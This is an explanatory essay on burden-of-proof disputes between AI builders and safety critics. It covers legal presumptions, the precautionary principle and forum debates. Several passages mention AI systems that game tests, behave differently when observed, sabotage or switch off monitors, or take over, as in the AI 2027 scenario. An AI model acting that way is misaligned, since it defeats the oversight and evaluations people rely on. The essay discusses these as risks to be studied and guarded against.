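# Burden of proof in disputes between AI builders and safety critics

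## What is a burden of proof, and what do AI builders and safety critics demand of each other?

A burden of proof is a duty to support a position. If the side with the burden doesn't meet it, the other side prevails. The term comes from law, but philosophers of argument also apply it to disputes that no judge will settle. Most arguments over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are disputes of this kind, and people who build AI systems and people who warn about them tend to place the burden on each other.

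Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated the builders' demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Looking back at the 2023 calls to pause AI development, he wrote that the question "was always: what would you do with the extra time?" The forum writer Akash (2023) stated the critics' demand in *Reframing the burden of proof*, also posted as *Shifting the burden of proof*, arguing that companies should prove their models safe and that nobody should expect outside auditors to prove them dangerous.

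A builder is a person or company that develops AI systems, or proposes a method or plan for doing so. A safety critic argues that a system, method or plan is too dangerous, or that nobody has shown it to be safe. One person can be both. Amodei's company trains some of the most capable models in the world, and his essay asks the whole industry to improve such models more slowly. In the same month, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) described the leaders of two rival developers warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Builders who give such warnings need to support them with evidence, and they still have the same burden of proof for their systems as any other builder.

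### The parts of a burden

Suppose a walker brings home wild mushrooms and proposes to cook them, and a housemate objects. If neither can identify the species, most households would not eat them. That is the default action, which is what happens if nobody proves anything. Since the default favours the housemate, the walker carries the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to run tests or gather facts, such as checking the gills against a field guide, and it might well fall on the housemate if she is a botanist. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone eats, and it is much higher for wild mushrooms than for a new brand of cereal.

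The burden of persuasion alone can decide a case, as it did in the dispute behind *Schaffer v. Weast*. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought their Maryland school district's education plan for him was inadequate, so they sent him to a private school and asked the district to cover the cost. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court said the burden belonged to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. Justice O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court, placed the burden on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents.

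O'Connor added that very few cases are so evenly balanced. That is a fair point about ordinary civil cases, where a party need only show that its claim is more likely true than not, so the burden decides only ties. The point is much weaker when the standard is high. A company that must show safety to near certainty loses whether the evidence makes safety 60% or 90% likely. A dispute about who must prove an AI system safe is therefore partly a dispute about how strong the proof has to be, though the people involved seldom say which they mean.

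The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion can also fall to different parties. In some jurisdictions, according to *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a chapter summary on US evidence law, a defendant who claims self-defence must first produce evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. A rule for AI could similarly require a company to test its model and publish the results, and require a regulator to persuade a court that the model was too dangerous to release.

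The distinction matters for one of Akash's arguments. *Shifting the burden of proof* points out that AI companies have more money, more expertise and better access to their models than independent auditors do. This is a strong reason to make companies produce the evidence, but it does not settle who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. The Schaffers had similarly argued that the school district held the relevant knowledge. O'Connor replied that the law already gave parents the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation, and the burden of persuasion stayed with the parents.

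### Presumptions where there is no judge

A claim has a presumption in its favour when it stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) begins its history of the idea with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote a textbook of rhetoric. Whately insisted that a presumption does not make a claim probable and means only that the claim was already established. He recognised a presumption in favour of every existing institution, and so against every change, but he also gave reformers a reply. Every restriction is an evil in itself, he said, so those who defend one must prove that it is necessary.

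Both sides of the AI dispute can use Whately's theory. A builder can call a limit on AI research a restriction and ask its supporters to prove it is needed. A safety critic can reply that the builder is the one proposing a change, and a very large one. Whately thought common sense would show where the presumption lay, which doesn't help much here. Godden and Walton count this as a gap in his theory. He also granted experts a presumption in their own field, but remarked that their bias in favour of their own importance often counts as much against them. Many critics discount builders' assurances for roughly this reason.

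Alfred Sidgwick, writing in 1884, doubted that a burden of proof binds anyone outside institutions with the authority to make rules. In ordinary argument, he thought, placing the burden on an opponent is "not to demand Proof at the point of the sword" but to ask a favour. An arguer who declines merely leaves the audience unconvinced. In AI disputes, this penalty affects critics more than builders. Unless a law, a contract or its own policy prevents it, a company that controls its own computers can train and release a model without convincing its audience, whereas a critic who convinces nobody leaves the company's plans unchanged.

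Later theorists looked for rules that would fit ordinary argument. In *Dialectics* (1977), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished two burdens. Whoever opens with an assertion carries the first throughout the debate, while the second, the burden of replying, passes back and forth. Godden and Walton make a related distinction between the global burden of making a whole case and the local burden of supporting a single claim within it. On their account, a presumption shifts a local burden, and rebutting the presumption normally takes less than conclusive proof of the opposite. In this sense, a critic who finds a flaw in one safety test gives the builder a duty to reply about that test, even if the critic has not shown that the system is dangerous.

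### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about "the burden of proof" for AI are often answering different questions:

- Is the claim true? The claim might be that a certain model would help a novice to make a weapon.
- What should be done meanwhile, while nobody knows? A company could train, release, restrict or wait.
- Who must specify an alternative? Builders often reply that a critic must say what should be done instead before the criticism counts. This reply is the demand for a concrete alternative.

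American special-education law, as O'Connor described it, has separate rules for who must persuade the judge, what happens during the dispute, and whether the objector must propose an alternative. The parents had to persuade the judge that the school's plan was inadequate. During the hearing, a "stay-put" rule kept the child in the current placement, regardless of who was right. The complaint had to propose a solution only "to the extent known and available", so a parent who could see that a plan was failing did not have to design a better one before complaining.

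Suppose a company wants its AI agent to update prescriptions in a hospital's records, and a pharmacist testing it sees it change a dose without instruction in 3 of 200 trials. If she says the agent makes such errors, she should produce the trial records. She does not have to explain the errors or build an agent that avoids them. She also does not decide whether the hospital uses the agent in the meantime, which depends on whether the hospital has a rule that new systems wait for approval. If she then recommends a rival product, she is making a new claim and needs evidence that the rival does better.

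Some critics choose to take on that extra burden. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Proposing this plan obliges Lifland to give reasons to think it would work, as well as reasons to fear the systems.

Amodei's question and Akash's demand are compatible. Amodei asked for an alternative, and Akash asked who should produce evidence and what should happen without it. A reader who accepts both demands would expect the builder to provide a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and anyone who wants a pause to provide a plan.

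### Arguing from ignorance

The argument from ignorance is the fallacy of treating a lack of proof against a claim as proof of it. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) gives two examples, that God exists because nobody has proved that he doesn't, and that God does not exist because nobody has proved that he does. Applied to AI, the fallacy is to conclude that a model is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous, or that it is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe. According to *Shifting the burden of proof*, some people who worked on tests of language models in 2023 in effect argued that models were safe because nobody had proved them dangerous, since they assumed a model was safe by default if the testers found nothing.

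Both arguments improve if the conclusion is about what to do. A critic who says "Nobody has shown that this model is safe, so do not release it yet" is applying a default action, not concluding anything about the model. A builder does the same by saying that nobody has shown a danger, so the release will go ahead. Neither commits the fallacy, but each must justify the default on grounds other than logic.

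Failing to find something can also be evidence that it isn't there. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the usual condition, which is that people would know the claim was true if it were. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there is no car. Hinton (2018), in the journal *Informal Logic*, accordingly separates the deductive fallacy from a reasonable but revisable inference. The condition fails for some of the dangers that worry safety critics most. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable models would try to escape or subvert human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. A clean result on such a test is therefore weak evidence of safety.

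A universal negative is a claim that something never happens. Some are easy to prove, such as the claim that a drawer holds no keys, because anyone can check the whole drawer. But an AI model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testing can only put an upper limit on how often it fails. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without a failure, a rate of about one failure in 333 uses is still plausible. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the trials, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently.

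Critics who want proof of safety know about this difficulty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to demonstrate safety to regulators before release. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he admitted that "safe" is too ill-defined a requirement and suggested starting with proofs that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. These claims are narrower but still universal negatives. Russell makes a more workable demand in Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. He asks developers to show that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold, and compares it to the one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown that people accept from nuclear power. Even so, with trials alone, it would take about three million without a failure to support a failure rate of one in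 a million per trial. In replies to *Reframing the burden of proof*, one reader preferred the term "burden of evidence", and another thought that a literal demand for proof would ban all AI development.

John Locke, who named the argument from ignorance in 1690, used the term differently, for a habit closer to the builders' demand. He meant requiring an opponent to accept one's proof "or to assign a better". ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance*, an entry from a French linguistics laboratory, quotes his answer that another man is not in the right "because I know not a better" way. A builder who treats a critic's lack of a plan as a sign that the system is safe makes this mistake. Asking for a plan is more reasonable when people must choose among the available courses of action, because a poor one may still be the best.

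### Priors in place of burdens

Some participants in the debate over pausing AI would drop the phrase "burden of proof". They would have each side state its prior, the probability it gives a claim before seeing the new evidence, and explain how it arrived at that number. They complain that saying "the burden is on you" stops a conversation, because it implies that the other side has nothing to do, and that it hides a choice of comparison. For example, someone who puts the burden on advocates of vaccination because putting things into one's body is unusual has already decided what vaccines resemble. The right comparison for AI is unsettled. One could treat AI as another new technology or as something like a meteor on course for Earth, or could start from surveys of experts.

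This seems a clear improvement for judging whether a claim is true, because it makes people argue about the comparison, which is often where they differ. But someone who reports seeing a unicorn can also claim a high prior for unicorns, and the proposal has no rule for deciding who must defend their prior.

A probability also doesn't settle what to do. Two people who agree that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm may still disagree about whether to release it, because they give different weights to false alarms (restricting a safe model) and missed harms (allowing a dangerous one). The estimate also won't change until somebody pays for a better test, and the company with the best access to the model may not want to. People cannot reason through every decision from scratch, so institutions will have defaults, whether or not anyone calls them burdens. For example, if the evidence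 is still unclear at the deadline for an application, a regulator has to either allow the release or stop it.

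## Does a critic owe an alternative?

Some of the most detailed arguments about whether critics must offer a concrete alternative come from a dispute over comment sections on LessWrong, an internet forum where many safety critics and some builders write.

### A flaw without a remedy

Zack M. Davis, who has written more than a hundred posts for the forum, thinks a critic doesn't owe an alternative. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (Davis, 2026) defends an argument from the year before that a critical comment is valuable because it alerts readers to a mistake. Its value therefore depends on what it says, not on whether the commenter has ever built or written anything. Davis once published a post that wrongly assumed a certain measure of size gives a finite number for every continuous function on the real line, when some of those functions grow without limit. A commenter pointed this out,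 and the correction would have been just as good from a professor, a school leaver or a language model.

Davis concedes that readers who can't tell whether a criticism is right may reasonably consider who made it, just as a novice builder prefers advice from people who have built houses. But a critic's earlier criticisms seem a better guide than anything else the critic has made, and they are often quicker to check.

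A flaw is also still a flaw when the critic is wrong about who caused it. Linch (2026), in *Bad Problems Don't Stop Being Bad Because Somebody's Wrong About Fault Analysis*, describes a friend who complained that a major AI company had left a safety problem unfixed for months. Somebody with inside knowledge explained that the responsible team was short of senior staff and computing power and was right to put other work first. But the friend's complaint was about the company, and the problem was still there. In a similar example from public health, passengers exposed to hantavirus on a cruise ship flew home, often on public flights, and people defended this by saying that the World Health Organization has no power to quarantine anyone. A more contagious virus would have spread regardless of who had the power to stop it.

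Linch allows an exception when a problem is impossible or far too expensive to fix, because it helps to tell the person complaining so. But showing that one team is not to blame rarely shows that nobody could fix the problem.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first was that people who misdiagnose a problem tend to propose bad remedies, such as giving more power to the group causing it. That is a good reason to distrust the remedy, but the problem may still be real. The second was that reporting a problem everyone knows about, such as high rents around San Francisco, adds nothing. This is often true, though details can still be news. For example, scientists know that many published results fail to replicate but still want to know which ones. Linch also asked whether an investigative journalist who exposes corruption must design a cure for it in the same article.

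A forum commenter who grew up under socialism described how the authorities required critics to offer an alternative. They welcomed "constructive criticism", which meant that nobody could complain about an existing arrangement without designing a fully working replacement. The people in power judged the replacement and could criticise it without offering anything better. In effect, nobody could criticise anything, and the fault always seemed to lie with the critic. The commenter proposed collecting complaints first and designing alternatives afterwards, because the people a system hurts often know things that its designers don't, even if they could never design a better system.

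### When the next-best option matters

Decisions do require comparisons, however. Suppose a company uses one AI model to watch another for sabotage and says that this monitor catches 95% of planted attempts. A critic repeats the test and finds that it catches 70%. The company's claim is false, whatever other monitors exist, but whether the company should replace the monitor depends on the best alternative. It should switch if that alternative catches 80% of attempts, but not if it catches 60%.

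A critic who finds a flaw in a monitor doesn't need to propose an alternative if the decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a company has a rule that no model runs unless its monitor catches at least 90% of planted attempts. If a critic shows that the monitor catches fewer, that is enough to stop the model. The flaw is only one consideration if the company is choosing among rival monitors, since the others may have flaws too.

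Even then, somebody has to compare the options, but it need not be the critic. The company probably knows which other monitors it has tried and what they cost. It can also decline to run the model, an alternative that no critic has to invent. A critic who recommends declining should address what would be lost without the model, since that is now part of the claim.

### Cheap to make, costly to check

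A more practical argument for the demand is that criticism can take longer to answer than to write. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) announced a three-year ban on one of LessWrong's most persistent critics. In it, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, guessed that a satisfactory reply to a critical comment takes about five times as long as the comment took to write. The critic can also stop at any point, while the author feels obliged to keep answering. A hostile questioner could therefore exhaust almost any author, however good the work.

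Habryka had made a related point in reply to Davis. Criticism is often wrong and, in most fields, hard to check, so a critic is in effect asking for a long conversation. Building something good is difficult, but other people can usually see that it works, so constructive work is a useful sign that a conversation with its maker will be worth the time. Habryka made an exception for fields such as computer security, where people can easily check a claim.

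AI safety has both sorts of criticism. If a critic supplies a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a nerve agent, the company can test the claim in minutes, and the critic's career is irrelevant. A critic who says that a model's goals will change as it becomes more capable is asking for weeks of attention, and Habryka's argument is strong in that case.

Duncan Sabien (2023) worries about what happens to builders. *Killing Socrates* portrays Socrates as someone who won arguments by attacking and never defending. He asked for definitions, professed ignorance and left the work of explaining to others. Sabien thinks one such critic is good for a city, but that if many people imitate him, builders get more trouble and less credit. The most sensitive builders leave, the proportion of critics rises, and then the next group leaves. Sabien would rather a critic who dislikes part of somebody's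 work spend 3,300 words suggesting a replacement than attacking it. One reader recognised the pattern and had quit running a summer programme connected with the forum's community after two years, because of criticism from people who did not help.

Davis accepts that questions are easier to ask than to answer but sees no harm in this. Davis argues that an honest author gains from a question that exposes a real flaw, and that readers can vote down a foolish one. An unanswered question also doesn't transfer the author's standing to the critic, since readers usually give more credit for a thorough answer than for the question. This argument depends on readers being able to tell good questions from bad ones. It is reasonable to assume they can when a question points out an algebra mistake, but much less so when it challenges a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.

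The evidence that critics drive builders away is thin. Habryka named several prominent writers whom the banned critic, Said Achmiz, had supposedly discouraged. Davis asked one of them, Scott Alexander, who could not remember any personal experience with Achmiz. Another, Jacob Falkovich, wrote in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz changed from bad to good once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. But Sabien did hold back a post because of Achmiz. Nobody has counted the builders who left or the errors that builders would have published without critics.

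Even if Habryka and Sabien are right about the downsides, their argument doesn't justify demanding that critics propose an alternative. It gives builders a reason to listen first to people who have done good work, but someone with that record can still report a flaw without proposing an alternative.

### "Write your own scenario"

Safety critics can make this demand too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who became one of the best-known safety critics, has asked people who criticised his own forecast to offer an alternative. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years. In one of two endings, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests take over and kill nearly everyone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues complained that claims about the future are often vague, encouraged readers to "debate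 and counter this scenario" and planned prizes for the best alternatives.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, accepted most of the AI 2027 story for the sake of argument. He doubted the last stage, in which the AI systems wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. He argued that if AI can transform the world's industry by 2030, people should also have far better defences by then, such as air filters and sensors in their buildings.

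In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) went through the essay point by point. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than his story and agreed that hostility to openly released AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right. He then challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, with a page on the defences people could start building now, a page on where the story departs from the original, and one to three pages on what happens afterwards, up to about 2035. He predicted, while hoping he was wrong, that Buterin would run into trouble writing it. For example, nobody might be able to build the defensive tools until 2028, when the leading company's AI could already be undermining anyone who tried to build them.

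Kokotajlo made the same request of Tom Davidson, asking for five pages. Davidson had argued in the comments that humans might strike deals with some AI systems against others. Lukas Finnveden doubted that humans would make such deals, but said a story in which they did might make the idea seem more likely to him.

One forum reader objected to the whole practice because writing a scenario means predicting many things, most of which have nothing to do with the criticism. Another critic had already shown, without writing a rival scenario, that very different curves fit the data behind the forecast's dates. Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, checked that critique for factual errors, agreed with parts of it and promised several changes to the write-up.

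A defender of Kokotajlo compared him to someone who redecorates a shared room after years of neglect. If people who didn't help complain, the defender argued, the decorator is entitled to ask them to paint the rest as they would like it. Another reader replied that someone who uses the room might be allergic to the new potted plants, and that it would be absurd to tell her she should have decorated it herself.

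Both are right about different complaints. If Buterin says only that the last stage of the story is implausible, he is like the person with the allergy, and the reasons in his essay are enough to deserve a reply. If he also says that defensive technology would keep people safe, he is making a forecast of his own, and it is reasonable to ask him for the order of events, because a defence plan can fail if one step comes too late. Kokotajlo asked for the scenario after answering the criticism, so he was not using the request to avoid it.

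The requests produced some scenarios. A reader who signs as shanzson wrote one, *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, because of the challenge to Buterin. In *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, the AI Futures Project welcomed another, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, which used the original story as a starting point. No one knows how many people kept a criticism to themselves because they had no time to write five pages.

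### What to ask for

"Give me something concrete" can mean at least four different things, and the pharmacist who saw an AI agent change a dose without instruction in 3 of 200 trials might be asked for any of them.

| The request | What the pharmacist would supply | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The exact flaw | Records of the 3 trials | "The agent sometimes changes doses without instruction" |
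| A failure story | How a wrong dose could get past the night staff to a patient | "The agent could harm someone here" |
| A better method | A rule that a pharmacist confirms every change | "Use the agent this way instead" |
| A full plan | Staffing, cost and a timetable for the confirmations | "The hospital should start this in March" |

A critic who disputes a factual claim needs only to identify the exact flaw. A critic who predicts harm usually also needs to explain how the failure would happen, and one who recommends switching methods needs to offer a better one. Only a critic who wants, for example, a hospital to commit money and staff needs a full plan, and even then the hospital's managers may be better placed to write it.

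"Don't use the agent yet" is also a claim about action, but it needs less support. The pharmacist has to show the flaw and say why waiting would do less harm than the errors. If the hospital managed without the agent last month, its old procedure is the alternative, so she doesn't have to design one.

People disagree about how detailed a failure story must be. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of. Refuting one method, such as a biological weapon, therefore does little to show that people would survive. This seems right if the AI is that much more capable and wants people dead. But a critic who doesn't name a method has to defend those two premises, because otherwise an opponent has nothing to examine. Buterin's defences would matter more in a world with several rival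 AI systems of similar strength, some of them on the side of humans, and whether to expect such a world is a disagreement about the premises.

Sometimes a builder can fairly ask a critic to do more than point out a flaw, without asking for a method of fixing it. Suppose the pharmacist complains one week that the agent interrupts her too often for confirmation, and the next week that it acts without confirmation. Reducing one fault tends to increase the other. The hospital can ask how many interruptions a day she would accept to avoid one wrong dose, and she can answer without knowing how the software works.

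Requests for an exact flaw have a weakness too, because they favour small criticisms over large ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses the suspicion that organisations welcome specific criticism to fend off criticism of their whole approach. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had posted a short, broad criticism and was often asked why he didn't say exactly which things were wrong. A critic who thinks a company should not be building superhuman AI at all can't point to a faulty line of code, but she can name the premise she rejects, for example that the company will notice dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. If builders count that as an exact flaw, the request is fair to broad criticism as well.

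### Which filter saves the most time

Suppose a builder receives 100 criticisms, of which 10 are valid, and needs an hour to check each one. If Habryka's ratio is about right, a criticism that takes an hour to deal with took about 12 minutes to write, so receiving 100 is plausible. Checking them all would take 100 hours and cover all 10 valid ones. Checking only those that come with an alternative would take 20 hours and cover 4 valid ones. Checking only those that identify an exact flaw would take 40 hours and cover 9. All these numbers are assumptions.

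If each criticism takes one hour to check, checking *n* criticisms saves a net *vs* − *n* hours, where *v* is the number of valid criticisms and *s* is the hours each valid one saves.

| Policy | Checked | Valid | Net hours if *s* = 20 | Net hours if *s* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 10 | 100 | −20 |
| Require an alternative | 20 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| Require an exact flaw | 40 | 9 | 140 | 32 |

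When valid criticisms save 20 hours each, requiring an alternative is worse than having no filter, because it discards six of the ten valid ones. When they save only 8 hours each, checking every criticism wastes time, and even this crude filter is an improvement. This may be part of why Davis and Habryka disagree, since whether someone wants a filter will depend on whether they think most valid criticisms catch serious errors or minor ones.

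Requiring an exact flaw does best in both columns, but the best policy depends on how much time a valid criticism saves. Checking everything finds one more valid criticism than requiring an exact flaw and takes 60 more hours, so it is the best policy when a valid criticism saves more than 60 hours. If each one saved 1,000 hours, checking everything would save a net 9,900 hours, against 8,960 for requiring an exact flaw and 3,980 for requiring an alternative. Catching a flaw that lets a model switch off its own monitoring could easily save that much. If a valid criticism saves less than about four and a half hours, all three policies lose time and the builder would do better to ignore criticism. With these numbers, requiring an alternative is never the best policy.

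That result could change if the alternatives were useful too. For the requirement to be the best policy, the alternative attached to a valid criticism would have to save more than 20 further hours if the criticism itself saves 20, or more than 5 if the criticism saves 8. But alternatives also take time to assess. If checking a criticism with a plan attached took three hours instead of one, the 60-hour gain in the table would fall to 20 hours, and the 12-hour gain would become a 28-hour loss. The calculation also leaves out the critics' own time, which matters a lot if they are required to write a five-page scenario.

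The ranking depends most on the assumption that nine of the ten valid criticisms can identify an exact flaw. If half of the ten were broad objections like Mowshowitz's and the builder rejected those, only 5 valid ones would remain among the 40. The net gain would drop to 60 hours when *s* is 20, which is less than checking everything, and to zero when *s* is 8, which is less than requiring an alternative. Finding the true proportions would take experiments on how groups use criticism, and they probably differ between a software bug and a dispute over a technical safety plan.

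A builder may also have less than 100 hours. In 40 hours, a builder would find about 4 valid criticisms by picking at random and 9 by applying the exact-flaw requirement, so a short-staffed builder should prefer that requirement however high the stakes.

Averages can mislead here because the criticisms a filter removes may be worth more than those it keeps. A nurse who notices that patients are getting the wrong doses may not know which component is at fault, let alone how to replace it. A sensible exception would be to check any warning of severe harm, however vague, and require critics to identify an exact flaw in all other cases.

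## Does the precautionary principle put the burden on builders?

Safety critics who want builders to carry the burden of proof can appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. Some of these rules put the burden on whoever wants to build something, but the best-known international version does not.

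### From Rio to Wingspread

The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* was adopted by 172 countries at a United Nations conference in 1992. Its Principle 15 bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof, and anyone who wants a measure presumably still has to show that it is worth the cost. A government that applied the rule to AI could refuse to require safety tests because they cost too much, but not merely because nobody had proved that AI models are dangerous.

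The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions like this a useful truism. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that costly steps against global warming should wait until people were sure it was a problem.

The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity, not on the public. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on it at a meeting in Wisconsin. They also wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action, so a critic would not need to propose one.

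Sunstein says that everything depends on what the proponent has to show. It also matters what happens if the proponent can't. The law professor Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein quotes, distinguishes four versions of the principle, and an AI company would fare very differently under each.

| Stewart's version | Who must persuade | What the company may do while the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
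| Nonpreclusion | Unspecified | Whatever the regulator decides, since doubt alone doesn't stop the regulator from acting |
| Margin of safety | Unspecified | Run systems below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | Builder | Release the model with the best safeguards available |
| Prohibitory | Builder | Not release the model |

The best-available-technology and prohibitory versions of the precautionary principle both require the builder to show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. A builder who fails to show this must stop under the prohibitory version, but can continue under the other by using the best available technology. So a critic could win the argument about the burden of proof and the model could still be released.

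### Versions for catastrophes only

Some philosophers would reserve the precautionary principle for the worst cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Stephen Gardiner's version, which starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious to use everywhere. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin requires choosing the first, even if the chance of getting only 5 is 1%.

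Gardiner therefore applies maximin only when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The dangers are realistic.

Sunstein himself later proposed a similar rule, the "anti-catastrophe principle," in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argued that regulators who can't assign probabilities should identify the worst-case scenarios and try to eliminate the worst of them, while still considering the cost of doing so and the new dangers it would create.

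Under these versions, the critic has to show that the catastrophe is realistic and that the cautious option is tolerable before the default changes. In the AI dispute, builders would probably contest the condition that people care little about the gains they would miss. A builder who expects AI to cure most cancers would not accept that condition.

### Does a strong version forbid everything?

Sunstein objects to strong versions of the principle mainly because they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. The principle can support a ban on nuclear power, but it also counts against the ban if coal would replace nuclear power and add to global warming. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from them. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water might force small water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic in them.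 Sunstein thinks people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks.

One reply to Akash's 2023 proposal that companies prove their models safe raised a similar worry about AI. Rules that are too strict could hold back a responsible company and let a less responsible one deploy the most powerful systems first.

The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers Sunstein with two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle that supports a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test. The version he favours restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. He thinks this covers greenhouse gas emissions, which could severely harm millions of people, but not a carbon tax, which by his figures would reduce world output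 by 1% to 3.5% by 2050. This version therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

Manson, reviewing *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Steel never says what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. This matters for AI. If a pause by careful companies could plausibly let a reckless rival build a catastrophic system, Steel's rule would count against the pause as well as against carrying on. Supporters of the pause would then need a different precaution, such as compulsory testing or a pause that also covered the rival. Whether they need one depends on how plausible it is that the pause would let the rival build such a system, which Steel's test can't settle.

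Gardiner's version avoids the contradiction because maximin doesn't apply when the cautious option could also end in disaster. In that case, the option doesn't guarantee the acceptable minimum that the rule requires. Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that most other rules would give the same answer. That seems right, although people sometimes refuse protection even when they would give up little for it, as the poll on global warming suggests.

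Sunstein's objection is strongest against a universal command to avoid risk. A licensing office doesn't face the same contradiction, because it decides whether an applicant has shown enough about a particular product. It can still do harm by keeping useful products off the market, but that harm can be weighed and doesn't make the rule incoherent. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, suggests that a law could include this harm in the decision by making the applicant prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

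### The reverse rule

Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, proposed the opposite in 2004. His proactionary principle places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions. He also wanted regulators to count the benefits a restriction would give up, and to judge technological risks by the same standard as natural ones. That would correct two of the biases Sunstein describes, a tendency to mind losses more than missed gains and a belief that nature is benign.

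However, a regulator could accept both corrections and still put the burden on builders. More's case for putting it on the regulator rests on the value of freedom, much as Whately's did when he called every restriction an evil in itself. It is most convincing when people try out a technology on themselves and can stop if it goes wrong, and less so when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

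American chemicals law shows what can happen when the regulator has the burden of proof. Under a 1976 statute, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. According to Sachs, it restricted five chemicals in 35 years. Ordering a company to test a chemical took the agency two to ten years. By 2011, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that companies had put on the market. Companies had little reason to look for dangers because only the government had to prove them. The European Union had meanwhile adopted a "No Data, No Market" rule, which required basic toxicity data for any chemical that a firm made or imported in quantities of ten tons or more. Congress overhauled the American law in 2016.

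This is a good reason to give builders the burden of producing evidence, but Sachs wants companies to carry the burden of persuasion as well. He argues that testing may never settle some questions, such as the effects of very low doses, so the law needs a default for them. He would put the burden on companies only where the threat is serious and some credible evidence supports it, a limit that the Wingspread Statement does not include.

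### The rule applied to AI

Akash's proposal was modelled on American drug approval. An AI company would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that its model was safe, and a government or government-approved body would review the evidence. He did not give such a regime more than a 50% chance, and he admitted that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would be enough.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and several colleagues, proposes that regulators list the dangers and set an acceptable level of risk for each, and that companies be required to show that they stay below it. The suggested limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These numbers are illustrative and lack a unit, such as per model or per year. A limit of 1 in 100,000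 for each model is much looser than the same limit for the whole industry. If 20 companies each released 10 models a year, and every model just met the limit, the total yearly risk would be about 1 in 500.

*Affirmative safety* describes three kinds of evidence a company could offer. Behavioural evidence comes from what a model does in tests, developmental evidence from how the company trained it, and cognitive evidence from inside the model. The paper proposes a way to check whether a company can read cognitive evidence. Testers would prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number of them would follow instructions only when they seemed to be under observation. The company would have to identify those using only its tools for examining a model's internal workings. The test is demanding, and it addresses a weakness of behavioural evidence, since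 a deceptive model can give the same answers as an honest one.

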